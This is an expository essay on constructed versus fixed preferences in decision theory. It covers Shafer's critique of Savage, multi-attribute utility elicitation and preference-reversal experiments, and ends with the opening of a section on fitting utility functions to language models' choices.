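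The argument is weaker when the decision is less like the gambler's. An insurer with the records of a million drivers is in nearly the same position as the gambler. The café owner may have little evidence for her 40%, and she may not be able to list the main ways the business could turn out. Running it may also change what she wants. She might be more convinced by the argument that she can't afford to lose her savings, whatever the odds. Shafer accepts that other arguments are sometimes better than the comparison with a gambler.

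If Shafer is right, the utilities in such an analysis are premises, and people normally revise premises when they find a conclusion hard to believe. Suppose the café owner sees the result, decides that she undervalued her evenings and changes a number. This would look like tampering with a measurement if her utilities were fixed, but Shafer's view treats it as a normal revision. She could also be fooling herself.

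When Shafer reprinted the article as *Savage Revisited* (1988), he credited Savage with freeing statisticians in the 1950s and 1960s from the idea that probabilities must be frequencies. But he complained that treating expected utility as the only rational standard had since held back other tools for judging probability and value.

### Choosing the states and outcomes

To make the comparison with a gambler, someone has to list the states and outcomes. Savage called a limited list a small world, and he thought it would be ridiculous to apply his theory to anything larger. Shafer adds that people construct the small world too, and that their decision can depend on how they construct it.

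Suppose a woman is offered a job abroad. She gives staying at home a utility of 0.8 and settling abroad 0.9, so she plans to go. Then she remembers that her partner has only an even chance of finding work there. She now gives settling abroad a utility of 1 if her partner finds work and 0.5 if not. The expected utility of going is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, so she plans to stay.

Defenders of the fixed-utility view can say that 0.9 was a mistake, because the utility of "settling abroad" should already have averaged over everything it might involve. But that average would have had to include her partner's prospects, which she hadn't yet thought of. She could also divide the outcomes further, by whether she makes friends or whether her parents stay healthy. Each division might change her plan again, and Savage's axioms include no rule for when to stop dividing.

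A person can't avoid the problem by using one probability function and one utility function for all her decisions. To do that, she would have to consider complete descriptions of the world, past and future. In *The Context-Sensitivity of Rationality and Knowledge*, Kim (2012) argues that people can't do this, so they can't have a duty to do it. He also argues that rational advice should stay the same when someone describes the same decision in more detail, and that using the same two functions for every decision fails this test too.

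Kim concludes that people have a stable set of background attitudes but construct the beliefs and desires they use in each decision, guided by the goal they adopt for it. Shafer had made a similar point about goals in a 1982 working paper. He recalls in *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40* (2016) that he argued people's goals don't have infinite detail, so they can score options without worrying about "the price of beans in China".

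David Krantz and Howard Kunreuther published a goal-based theory of choice in 2007, and Shafer thinks it resembles his own. Their theory may be harder to use than expected utility. The blog post *goals and plans* (2007) praises it warmly, but the writer admits he gets confused whenever he tries to explain it.

### Constructing a probability

In *Constructive Probability*, Shafer (1981) had already argued that people construct probabilities by comparing their evidence to standard examples with known chances. On Shafer's view, when a doctor says that a patient has a 70% probability of infection, she means that her evidence supports infection about as strongly as knowing that a random device produces a result 70% of the time would support that result. Her statement doesn't imply that she held a 70% belief before she considered the evidence.

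Shafer's theory of belief functions uses a different standard example, in which the evidence is like a message with a known chance of being reliable. He once applied both this theory and the usual Bayesian one to his own house in Kansas, which an earlier owner had built in stages. He wanted to know whether the kitchen or the room next to it was the original building, and he had hints from the ceiling, the crawl space and his neighbours.

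Suppose one neighbour says it was the kitchen, and we compare her to a witness who is reliable 70% of the time. Her report establishes that it was the kitchen if she is reliable, and gives us no information if she isn't. The belief-function analysis therefore assigns a belief of 0.7 to the kitchen and none to the other room, leaving 0.3 uncommitted. A Bayesian has to divide the remaining 0.3 between the rooms. If she starts with even odds and assumes that an unreliable neighbour names a room at random, the kitchen gets a probability of 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85.

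Now a second neighbour, who is independent of the first and reliable 60% of the time, says it was the other room. The two neighbours can't both be reliable, so we rule out that case, which had a chance of 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. In the remaining cases, only the first is reliable (0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28), only the second is (0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18) or neither is (0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12). We divide each of these chances by their total, 0.58, to get the new degrees of belief.

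| Evidence | Belief in kitchen | Belief in other room | Uncommitted | Bayesian probability of kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First neighbour | 0.70 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| Both neighbours | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.59 |

Both analyses use the same judgments of the neighbours' reliability, but they produce different numbers because they compare the evidence to different things. Shafer thinks we should use whichever comparison fits the problem better, though he does not guarantee that either will work.

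On the fixed-utility view, the price someone sets on a betting ticket can reveal a probability she already had. Shafer allows people to use constructed degrees of belief as betting rates, but he thinks the numbers get their meaning from comparison with the standard examples.

### Pratt's objection

In the published discussion of *Savage Revisited*, the statistician John Pratt replied that preferences that conflict with expected utility, such as intransitive ones, are incoherent, and that trying to justify them is "a waste of time". Pratt worked with Howard Raiffa, a founder of decision analysis, which helps people make decisions by breaking them into parts. Raiffa also regarded the Bayesian ideal as the only rational one, though he was realistic about how close his clients could get to it.

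Shafer answers objections like this by saying that Bayesian theory and his own are both ways of making an argument, not norms. Such an argument may or may not persuade anyone in a given case. He compares his method to a medicine that an analyst might prescribe but that might not work. The psychologist Amos Tversky, who worked with Shafer on these ideas, agreed with him that Pratt's language went too far, but admitted that he also agreed with Raiffa when the two of them talked.

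Pratt's objection is strongest against someone whose preferences already form a cycle. It is weaker against someone who hasn't yet formed her preferences, because she isn't incoherent and, as Thornley showed, an agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid exploitation. Even when someone's preferences form a cycle, the axioms only require her to give up some preference, without specifying which one.

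The two sides disagree less than Pratt's tone suggests. Raiffa and his colleague Ralph Keeney had long emphasized that a good Bayesian analysis is constructive. They could accept that a client builds her utilities during the analysis and still insist that she build them to satisfy Savage's axioms. Kim takes a similar position, keeping the axioms as a test of coherence within each small world. Shafer's disagreement with them is about whether the axioms should always govern the construction.

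### States and outcomes as part of the representation

Savage's theorem derives only probabilities and utilities. In *Constructive Decision Theory*, Blume, Easley and Halpern (2009) also derive the states and outcomes. They point out that real choices don't come with a list of states. For example, an investor choosing between "buy 100 shares of IBM" and "leave the money in the bank" works out the relevant states by asking when one would turn out better than the other.

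In their theory, people choose among simple programs. A program can be a basic action, such as buying IBM shares, or it can make the action depend on a test, such as "if the broker recommends IBM, buy IBM; otherwise buy Google". They prove that if a person's preferences among programs satisfy certain axioms, we can find sets of states and outcomes, along with probabilities and utilities, such that she prefers the program with the higher expected utility.

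The main axiom is a version of what mathematicians call cancellation. If one investor follows the program above and another follows its reverse, buying Google if the broker recommends IBM and IBM otherwise, then one of them buys IBM and the other buys Google whatever the broker says. The result is the same as if one had simply bought IBM and the other Google. The axiom therefore rules out preferring the first program to simply buying IBM while also preferring the reverse program to simply buying Google.

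Blume and colleagues apply the theory to an experiment on lung cancer treatment by McNeil and others. Of 100 people who have surgery, 90 survive the period just after the operation, 68 are alive after a year and 34 after five years. For radiation, the numbers are 100, 77 and 22. When the experimenters gave these figures, 18% of people preferred radiation. When they gave the numbers of deaths instead (10, 32 and 66 for surgery and 0, 23 and 78 for radiation), 44% preferred it.

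In the theory of Blume and colleagues, "90 live" and "10 die" are separate tests, and a person need not recognize that they are equivalent. Someone who doesn't may prefer surgery under one description and radiation under the other, and still maximize expected utility over her own states. Blume and colleagues represent someone who does see the equivalence by adding it to a list of things she takes for granted about the world. In a theory that starts with fixed states, the two descriptions would be treated as the same, so anyone who changed her answer would be inconsistent.

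This makes some apparently inconsistent choices consistent, but it also makes the theory harder to refute. If we can always say that a person failed to see that two descriptions meant the same thing, we learn less from her choices about what she values. We would need separate evidence of what she understood, which we could get, for instance, by asking her how many people die if 90 out of 100 live.

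The theory is also less constructive than its name suggests. It takes the person's preferences among programs as given and constructs only the states, outcomes, probabilities and utilities that represent them. Shafer thinks people construct the preferences as well. But Blume and colleagues allow preferences to be incomplete, in which case several utility functions may represent them. They suggest that having several may reflect a person's lack of confidence about her own tastes, perhaps because she hasn't had time to think.

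A later paper, *Language-based Decisions* (2021), replaces the basic actions with instructions to make some sentence true, such as "make it the case that I own IBM shares". The person has to decide what else would be true if she carried out the instruction. Buying the shares with her savings, for example, would leave her in a different state from buying them with borrowed money. So what the option is depends partly on how she fills in the details.

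### How much people bring to a decision

People may differ in how much they have to construct. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff described a range of positions. At one end, people have ready-made values on every question, and a researcher only has to ask clearly. At the other end, they have a few basic values and must derive an answer to anything more specific. In between, they have stable views about some parts of a question and must work out how the parts fit together.

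Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2006) defend a position close to this view in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*. They argue that people can't know what they want in every possible situation, so people build specific preferences from more basic values and look for cues as they do. The cues may come from someone who wants to help, or from an advertiser or politician who wants to persuade them.

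*Valuing Environmental Resources* (Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1992) describes an experiment that shows how someone can have stable values on one question but not on a closely related one. Participants judged how serious a death from each of 34 causes was for society, as a multiple of a standard loss, which was $1,000,000 for one group and $10,000 for the other. If participants had dollar values in mind, the second group's multiples should have been a hundred times larger, but they were almost the same. A death caused by alcohol got an average multiple of 0.91 in the first group and 0.89 in the second, which implies losses of $910,000 and $8,900. The two groups' averages had a correlation of 0.94 across the 34 causes.

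Gregory and colleagues conclude that people had consistent views about which deaths were more serious, but didn't hold those views as dollar amounts. A researcher who asked only the first group would have got orderly dollar values and could easily have mistaken them for values people already had. People's values are closely linked to market prices for familiar goods such as groceries, less closely for cars and houses, and perhaps not at all for clean air or an endangered species.

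### Methods for building preferences

If people construct their values during elicitation, the analyst should help them construct those values well. Gregory and colleagues compare the analyst to an architect building something rather than an archaeologist uncovering what is already there.

Analysts usually ask people to list their objectives before comparing the options. Carenini and Poole, in *Constructed Preferences and Value-focused Thinking*, describe this as a move from focusing on alternatives to focusing on values, and they discuss what it means for software that elicits its users' preferences. Someone who starts by comparing two flats will tend to notice how they differ. If she starts with her objectives, she may realize that she cares about something neither advertisement mentions.

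The next step is often multi-attribute utility, a method that scores each option on several attributes and combines the scores. In the simplest version, the utility of option x is

$$U(x) = \sum_i w_i\,u_i(x_i), \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

where u_i gives the worst level of attribute i a score of 0 and the best level a score of 1, and w_i is the weight of the whole change from worst to best. The weight therefore depends on the range. If every flat on a list costs about the same, rent should get a low weight, even from someone who cares a lot about money. The formula also requires the value of one attribute not to depend on the levels of the others. If a garden is worth more to someone when the flat is quiet, she can't just add the scores.

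Gregory and colleagues proposed using this method to put a dollar value on environmental damage. Researchers normally ask a large sample of people how much they would pay to prevent or repair the damage. Gregory and colleagues think that this question is too hard to answer in one step and that many people reasonably refuse to pay for damage a company caused. In one study of air quality, 35% of people either gave no figure or said they would pay nothing, even though they reported on other scales that they strongly valued cleaner air.

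To apply their method to a chemical spill in Lake Michigan, an analyst would convene three to ten groups of people with different interests in the lake, with three to seven people in each. Scientists would explain what happened, and the groups would list what matters to them, such as scenery, genetic diversity, health and trade. They would then break these down until each had a concrete measure, such as the number of dead fish per acre of beach.

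The groups then score each measure and weight the attributes, while the analyst checks that their answers are consistent. If someone says that the change on scale A is twice as good as the change on B, and the change on B is four times as good as the change on C, she should also say that the change on A is eight times as good as the change on C. If she doesn't, the analyst asks her to reconsider all three judgments. To convert the total into dollars, the analyst needs at least one loss with both a utility and a known price, such as a ton of fish lost to a fishery, and preferably several as a check.

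The last step is sensitivity analysis, in which the analyst changes the scores and weights to see which of them affect the result. If two groups disagree mainly because of one weight, the analyst can ask whether either would accept a small change.

The method has drawbacks. It would question fewer than a hundred people where a normal survey might question thousands, so it trades breadth for depth. Some people find it repugnant to put numbers on nature at all. When Gregory and colleagues wrote, nobody had yet used multi-attribute utility in this kind of valuation, so they were defending an untested proposal. They also accept that their method would influence people's values, as they think every method does. Its advantage is that it leaves a record of how the values were built, which others can criticize.

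### One decision with two utilities

Suppose a tenant can renew the lease on her flat or give it up and enter a draw for a flat in a housing cooperative. She likes the cooperative flat best, so it has a utility of 1. If she loses, she will have to take a room in a shared house on the edge of the city, which has a utility of 0. Her chance of winning is 70%, so entering the draw has an expected utility of 0.70. She should enter if the utility of her present flat is below 0.70 and stay if it is higher.

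An analyst first uses the standard gamble, and the tenant says she would be indifferent between her present flat and a 60% chance of the cooperative flat. This gives her present flat a utility of 0.60, so she should enter the draw. The analyst then asks about each attribute separately.

| Attribute | Weight | Score of present flat | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Commute | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
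| Security of tenancy | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.75 |

By this route, the same flat has a utility of 0.75, and she should stay.

On the fixed-utility view, at least one of these numbers is wrong, and the analyst needs to know how reliable each method is to estimate the true utility. If the analyst trusts both methods equally, the best estimate is the average, 0.675, and the tenant should enter the draw. But suppose repeated answers to the gamble question vary with a standard deviation of 0.10 and repeated attribute scores with one of 0.05. If neither method is biased, the analyst should give the attribute scores four times as much weight. The estimate then becomes (0.60 + 4 × 0.75)/5 = 0.72, and the tenant should stay.

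On the constructive view, the analyst asks why the answers differ. The tenant explains that when she thought about the gamble, she was worried that her landlord would sell the flat. When she weighted the attributes, she was mostly thinking about money. The analyst can then find out how much the weight on security matters. If this weight is w, and rent and commute share the rest in the same proportion as before, her present flat has a utility of

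$$U = 0.875(1-w) + 0.25w = 0.875 - 0.625w$$

This is 0.75 when w is 0.20 and falls to 0.60 when w is 0.44. Her choice changes at 0.70, where w is 0.28 and the commute has a weight of 0.27. These weights are almost equal, so the tenant can replace a question about utilities with the easier question of whether the difference between an insecure and a secure tenancy matters more to her than the difference between a long and a short commute.

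Suppose she decides that it does, and raises the weight on security to 0.35. Her present flat now has a utility of about 0.66. When the analyst repeats the gamble question, she realizes she had forgotten about the long journey from the shared house, and raises her answer from 60% to 65%. The two estimates now nearly agree, and she enters the draw. Simple averaging led to the same choice but gave her no reason for it. If she had decided her commute mattered much more than security, she would have stayed.

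She may also be unable to decide. An analyst who holds the fixed-utility view can still advise her by comparing the possible mistakes. If the true utility is 0.60, staying is worse than entering the draw by 0.10, and if it is 0.75, entering is worse by 0.05. If the two are equally likely, she should enter. An analyst who holds the constructive view might say that the comparison with a gambler has not settled the matter, and look for another argument.

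The disagreement only matters for some decisions, as the table shows.

| Chance of winning the draw | Flat worth 0.60 | Flat worth 0.675 | Flat worth 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Stay | Stay | Stay |
| 65% | Enter | Stay | Stay |
| 70% | Enter | Enter | Stay |
| 80% | Enter | Enter | Enter |

If her chance of winning were 50% or 80%, she could leave the gap alone.

### What makes one construction better than another

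The tenant's case also raises the most serious problem for the constructive view. If the analyst helps form her values, an analyst who works for her landlord could help her form values that favour staying. He could ask about five advantages of a short commute and mention security once, and her final weights might still be perfectly coherent.

Coherence therefore can't be the only standard, because weights of 0.20 and 0.44 on security both give coherent utility functions but lead to opposite choices.

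Gregory and colleagues offer five criteria for a good method. It should cover all the kinds of value that matter to people, and avoid questions that many will refuse to answer. It should leave out considerations irrelevant to the purpose, such as whether people dislike the company that caused a spill when a court only wants to know the size of the loss. It should let people express their values without having to become experts on the facts. And it should ask the question that needs an answer, which may not be how much people would pay.

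The landlord's analyst would fail these criteria because he neglected something that matters to the tenant. But this judgment relies on a value she had before he arrived. If she had no view about security, nobody could say that he left it out. The criteria therefore suit a moderate version of the constructive view, such as that of Fischhoff and colleagues or Kim, in which people bring some stable values to a decision and construct the rest. If people bring no stable values, as a more extreme version holds, it is hard to see how one coherent construction could be worse than another.

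The moderate version suggests a practical test. Two analysts could work with the tenant separately, using different methods, and then show her both results and the reasons for them. If she rejects one result because it left out something she cares about, she has grounds for preferring the other. If the results conflict and she finds nothing wrong with either, her basic values may not settle the question.

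If the analysts agree, it may be because they have discovered her utility function, as a defender of the fixed-utility view would say, or because they both divided the problem into rent, commute and security. It would be better evidence of discovery if analysts who worked independently and divided the problem differently arrived at the same number.

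## What experiments on people show about constructed preferences

If people have fixed utilities, they should rank two options the same way under two equivalent methods, except for noise, but if they construct their preferences, the rankings may differ in a predictable direction. Psychologists have tested this by looking for preference reversals, in which the two methods produce opposite rankings. Shafer relied on findings like these when he rejected Savage's axioms as norms.

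### Choosing one bet and asking more for another

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) gave students pairs of bets with similar expected values. In one pair, the safer bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, for an expected value of $3.95. The long shot had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, for an expected value of $3.94.

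In the first experiment, 173 students saw pairs of bets, each made up of a safer bet and a long shot, and chose the one they would rather play. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each. Someone who would rather play the safer bet should ask more for it. But when students had chosen the safer bet, they asked more for the long shot 83% of the time. When they had chosen the long shot, they asked more for the safer bet only 6% of the time.

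In the second experiment, students named the highest price they would pay for each bet. In the third, 14 students actually played the bets, and Lichtenstein and Slovic used the procedure of Becker, DeGroot and Marschak to give them a reason to price the bets honestly.

| Experiment | Chose safer bet, priced long shot higher | Chose long shot, priced safer bet higher | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
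| Selling prices, imaginary bets | 42.5% | 3.1% | 54.4% |
| Buying prices, imaginary bets | 27.1% | 12.7% | 60.2% |
| Selling prices, real bets | 32.1% | 4.8% | 63.1% |

Braga (2003), in *Preference Reversal*, argues that the challenge to rational choice theory comes from the imbalance between the two kinds of reversal, since a rational person might sometimes make random mistakes. But random mistakes can also produce an imbalance. Let p be the probability that someone truly prefers the safer bet, r the probability of a mistake in choosing and s the probability of a mistake in pricing. Then

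$$\text{common reversals} - \text{rare reversals} = (2p-1)(s-r)$$

If p is 10%, and people make mistakes in 40% of choices but only 5% of price comparisons, 34.5% of answers will show the common reversal and 6.5% the rare one.

Random mistakes that happen less than half the time can't turn a majority into a minority. In the third experiment, students chose the safer bet 57% of the time but priced the long shot higher 70% of the time. When Lichtenstein and Slovic solved for p, they found no possible value that fitted any of their three experiments. The 57% majority is small and comes from only 84 choices, but later studies found larger majorities.

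Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the experiment in a Las Vegas casino (*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*). Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* describes one pair of bets, each with an expected value of nine 25-cent chips. Gamblers chose the two bets about equally often, but 88% asked a higher price for the long shot, including 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet. A gambler's choice was therefore almost no help in predicting which bet they would price higher.

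Plott, who later proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, expected preference reversals to disappear under proper economic conditions. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Grether and Plott (1979) tried to eliminate them. They considered thirteen objections, including that people behave oddly when they know the experimenters are psychologists. One group received a flat $7, and the other played for real money. When people chose the safer bet, the prices they gave conflicted with that choice 56% of the time in the first group and 70% of the time in the second.

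Grether and Plott also worried that the word "sell" made people bargain. So they asked another group what exact sum would make them indifferent between the money and the bet, and found about as many reversals. As Braga recounts, other economists then tried larger nominal prizes, a second round of practice, and cash on the participants' desks. Reversals became less common in some of these experiments but remained frequent.

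### Cyclic preferences or mismatched prices

Someone who reverses may have cyclic preferences, like the stamp collector, or the price she names for a bet may differ from the sum she would accept in a direct choice. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The Causes of Preference Reversal*, separated these explanations by offering people a sum of cash between their prices for the two bets.

Suppose someone chooses a safer bet over a long shot, but prices the safer bet at $3 and the long shot at $5. The experimenter then asks her to choose between $4 and each bet in turn.

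| $4 or the long shot? | $4 or the safer bet? | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Long shot | $4 | Cyclic preferences |
| $4 | $4 | Price of long shot too high |
| Long shot | Safer bet | Price of safer bet too low |
| $4 | Safer bet | Both prices wrong |

Only 10% of the reversals came from cyclic preferences. The other 90% came from prices that didn't match people's choices, and nearly two-thirds of all reversals came from overpricing the long shot alone.

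Tversky and colleagues also avoided the Becker, DeGroot and Marschak procedure, which guarantees honest prices for lotteries only if people's preferences satisfy the independence axiom. They used each person's prices just to determine which bet that person played, so only the order of the prices mattered. Reversals still occurred at the usual rate of 40% to 50%.

These results also limit what a money pump can do. A trader could exploit most of these people only if they agreed to trade at the prices they had named. The person in the example would refuse to pay $5 for the long shot if she remembered that she preferred $4 to the long shot.

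"Too high" here means compared with her choices, and Slovic warns against assuming that choices show what she truly prefers. A pricing bias could reconcile her prices with a fixed utility only if it were larger for some bets than for others, because adding the same amount to every price, as in the simple formula for the fixed-utility view, can't change their order. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, selling prices averaged $3.56 above expected value for the long shots and 7 cents below it for the safer bets. To recover a fixed utility from such prices, a researcher needs a theory of which bets people overprice and a reason to trust some other method more.

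### How the form of the answer changes the weights

Lichtenstein and Slovic think people price an attractive bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downwards, usually by too little. One student defended his price for a bet by saying it was less than half the prize, though his chance of winning was only 7 in 36. He said he had looked at the odds when choosing between bets, but at the points when naming a price.

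The second experiment supports this explanation. Across its 49 pairs of bets, more people priced the long shot higher when its prize was larger relative to the safer bet's (a correlation of 0.55), but the relative size of the prizes had almost no relation to which bet people chose (−0.03). The difference between the possible losses strongly predicted choices (0.82) but not prices.

In 1988 Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Paul Slovic developed these ideas into contingent weighting, a theory in which the weight of each attribute depends on how people have to answer. For bets that pay x with probability p and otherwise nothing, a simple version is

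$$V_m(p,x) = \theta_m \ln p + \ln x$$

where θ_m is the weight that method m gives to probability relative to money. Take a 94% chance of $3 and a 5% chance of $56.70, which have almost the same expected value. If θ is 1.2, the safer bet scores 1.02 and the long shot 0.44. If θ is 0.8, they score 1.05 and 1.64. Someone whose θ is above 1 when she chooses and below 1 when she sets prices will reverse, even if she applies both weights without error.

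One reason the weights change is compatibility, meaning that people who must answer in dollars focus more on dollars. When Slovic, Dale Griffin and Tversky replaced some cash prizes with prizes such as a cinema pass or a restaurant dinner, reversals fell from 41% to 24%. They didn't disappear, so compatibility is probably only part of the explanation.

Another reason is that people tend to favour the more important attribute when choosing, perhaps because this is easier to justify. In one study Slovic describes, 67% of people chose a road-safety programme that saved more lives over one that cost less per life saved. Other groups saw the same programmes with one number missing, and filled it in to make the two equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4% of them would have chosen the programme that saved more lives.

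People also reverse their preferences when no risk is involved. Tversky and colleagues offered people $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years, and 74% chose the earlier payment. When asked for the smallest immediate sum they would accept in place of each payment, 75% named a higher sum for the later one. Occasional mistakes in applying a single ranking can't produce such large majorities in opposite directions. This seems to me stronger evidence against a fixed ranking than the original experiments with bets.

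### Constant utilities with a changing response process

A change in someone's ranking doesn't mean that everything behind it has changed. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992), in *A Change-of-Process Theory for Contextual Effects and Preference Reversals*, proposed that people keep the same utilities and subjective probabilities but combine them differently in different tasks. If u(x) is the utility of a prize and s(p) the subjective weight of its probability, then a rating of how attractive the bet is depends on a sum, while a price depends on a product:

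$$\text{rating: } k\,s(p) + u(x) \qquad\qquad \text{price: } s(p)\,u(x)$$

The constant k puts the two quantities on the same scale. Suppose s(94%) is 0.9, s(5%) is 0.1, u($3) is 2, u($56.70) is 20 and k is 30. When someone rates the bets, the 94% chance of $3 scores 29 and the 5% chance of $56.70 scores 23. When she prices them, the scores are 1.8 and 2.0, so the order reverses.

Mellers, Chang and colleagues (1992) tested this theory in *Preferences, Prices, and Ratings in Risky Decision Making* by asking 48 students to judge 36 bets in several ways. If people rate a bet by adding the prize and the chance of winning, a bigger prize should raise the rating by the same amount whatever the chance. If they price a bet by multiplying the two, a bigger prize should raise the price more when the chance is high. As the theory predicts, the ratings rose in nearly parallel lines as the prize increased,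 while the prices rose more steeply for bets with a higher chance of winning.

The students' rankings depended heavily on the method. Among 55 pairs with matched expected values, the safer bet ranked higher in this share of pairs:

| Method | Safer bet ranked higher |
|---|---|
| Selling price | 2% |
| Buying price | 25% |
| Comparing the two bets directly | 60% |
| Rating attractiveness | 89% |

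Mellers and colleagues then gave 24 other people a financial reason to rank the bets the same way each time, but reversals were about as common as before. The median rate of transitivity violations in the comparisons was only 2% of triples, so one method can produce an almost perfectly coherent ranking that another method contradicts. The theory needed another rule to explain these comparisons, because the strengths of people's preferences didn't add up as they would if each bet had a fixed value.

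In *Utility invariance despite labile preferences* (1995), Mellers, Weber and colleagues extended the approach to how people choose between apartments and how they rate them, allowing either the strategy or the weights to change. They concluded that, with the right models, utilities are stable and have meaning beyond the task used to measure them.

This is the best evidence here for something fixed. The value of $56.70 and the weight of a 5% chance stay constant, but people construct their judgment of the whole bet from them. The theory therefore fits the moderate constructive view better than the claim that people already have a complete ranking of bets.

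There is also disagreement about whether to trust people's prices or their choices. The rule for prices in this theory resembles expected utility, so someone who accepts expected utility as the standard might trust prices. But Tversky and colleagues found that most reversals came from prices that were too high given people's own choices. A researcher who assumes that one method reveals the true preference could therefore pick either prices or choices.

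### Coherent arbitrariness

In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) studied whether an irrelevant number could change how much people value things. They showed 55 business students six products and asked whether they would buy each for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then named the most they would pay for each product, knowing that either answer might lead to a real purchase.

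| Product | Average price, lowest fifth of numbers | Average price, highest fifth of numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 |
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 |

Each fifth contained about eleven students, so the exact amounts are uncertain. But over 95% of students valued the keyboard above the trackball and the rare wine above the average one. Students in the lowest fifth valued the rare wine at about 1.36 times as much as the average wine, and those in the highest fifth valued it at about 1.35 times as much.

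At $25, a student with the lowest group's average valuation of the rare wine would not buy it, while one with the highest group's would. A change in the unit of a fixed utility function can't explain this difference, because money is one of the things the students were comparing.

The students might have taken the number as a hint about quality. To rule out missing information as the explanation, Ariely and colleagues played a loud, unpleasant tone to 132 people. They asked some of them whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. Everyone in these two groups then named the lowest payment they would accept to hear it for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. The 10-cent group asked for 40 cents on average and the 50-cent group for 60 cents. Both groups asked for more when the tone was longer, in similar proportions, and the gap between them didn't shrink over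 nine rounds.

In another experiment, with longer tones, the order of the questions also affected people's prices. People who priced a 100-second tone first asked for $3.78, but those who priced it after two longer tones asked for $2.01. The price of a 600-second tone was $5.16 when it came first and $7.15 when it came last. People seem to have guessed their first price and then adjusted the later ones to fit it.

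We can write someone's price for option i as

$$\text{price}_i = k \times q_i$$

where q_i reflects how good or bad the option is compared with the others, and k sets the level of all her prices. If an irrelevant number determines k at the start of a session, every later answer can still be consistent. She will ask more for longer tones, and her prices will never form a cycle. But she would have given equally orderly answers with a different k.

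Consistent answers in one session don't prove that a person had a fixed scale of preferences beforehand. Ariely and colleagues point out that someone who remembers all her earlier choices and accepts transitivity will never violate it, whatever led to her first choice. To test for a fixed scale, a researcher has to start separate sessions with different questions and compare the results.

A further experiment makes it less likely that people treated the numbers as information. It used three different tones, each with its own suggested payment. One group saw 10, 50 and then 90 cents, and another saw the same amounts in reverse. By the third tone, both groups had seen all three numbers and so had the same information, but the first number still affected their answers more than the most recent one. The group that started at 90 cents asked for 63 cents, while the group that started at 10 cents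 asked for 45.

### Which results separate the two views

After their third experiment, Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 students and pressed them to remove their reversals. Six changed their answers after a little persuasion, three changed only after the experimenter explained how a money pump could exploit them, and two refused. Either view can explain these results, just as either can explain Savage's change of mind about the Allais paradox. However, some students may just have wanted to satisfy the experimenter.

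Evidence from market experience is also ambiguous. Slovic reports that reversals survived in some trading experiments but disappeared in others that combined repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Cox and Grether (1993), in *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, compared an auction with individual pricing. The two gave similar results in the first round, including reversals, but different results by the fifth, so repetition alone doesn't explain the auction's effect. Bidders also adjusted their bids towards the market price. Like other kinds of practice, the auction may have revealed people's preferences or only taught them a rule.

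An auction can separate these explanations if different groups start with different irrelevant numbers. If trading helps people discover fixed values, the groups' prices should converge. Ariely and colleagues ran such auctions for unpleasant tones with 53 students, in groups of six to eight. Some groups first considered a payment of 10 cents and others a payment of $1. Over nine rounds, bids converged within groups but not between the two conditions. The average payment per tone was 8 cents in the 10-cent condition and 59 cents in the $1 condition. Trading did not lead the groups to a common value, though it might for goods people trade every day.

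Collins and James (2015), in *Response mode and stochastic choice together explain preference reversals*, gave people cash and asked what chance of winning a prize would persuade them to swap it for a lottery. This produced fewer preference reversals than asking for prices in money, and a model of random choice could explain those that remained. A defender of the fixed-utility view could accept these results, since changing the form of the answer removes some of the bias and the rest can be explained as noise.

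If each person has a fixed attitude to risk, someone who seems more cautious than others under one method should also seem more cautious under another. But Collins and James found that people's estimated risk attitudes did not correlate across methods. Noisy estimates could hide a weak correlation, but the estimates of how randomly people chose did correlate across methods. They also found that people who made more errors within a method could show fewer reversals between methods. A low rate of reversals is therefore weak evidence that someone has a stable utility function.

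Other results count against the extreme constructive view, on which people bring nothing stable to a decision. After one experiment, Ariely and colleagues asked people to rank the tone among other annoyances, such as missing a bus or running out of toothpaste. The irrelevant numbers had changed how much money people wanted for hearing the tone, but they had no detectable effect on its ranking. People's dislike of the tone seems to have been more stable than the price they put on it. But *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value* reports cases in which people had no settled sense of whether an experience was good or bad, even after sampling it.

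## Utility functions fitted to the choices of language models

Ariely and colleagues warned that someone who remembers her earlier choices can make her later ones consistent with them. Researchers can rule this out with a language model by asking each question separately, so that it has no earlier answers to remember. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did this with 23 models and found that the answers were still consistent with one another. They concluded that large models have value systems of their own and don't just repeat biases from their training data.

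### From A-or-B answers to utilities

Mazeika and colleagues used 500 short descriptions of outcomes. Some are personal, such as receiving a kayak, and others concern the world, such as an asteroid causing global devastation or Japan granting citizenship to a group of AIs. In each prompt, they presented two outcomes as options A and B, asked which "implied state of the world" the model would prefer, and told it to answer with only a letter. They asked each question ten times with the options in each order. If a model picked the kayak in 15 of the 20 answers, they recorded a 75% preference for it.

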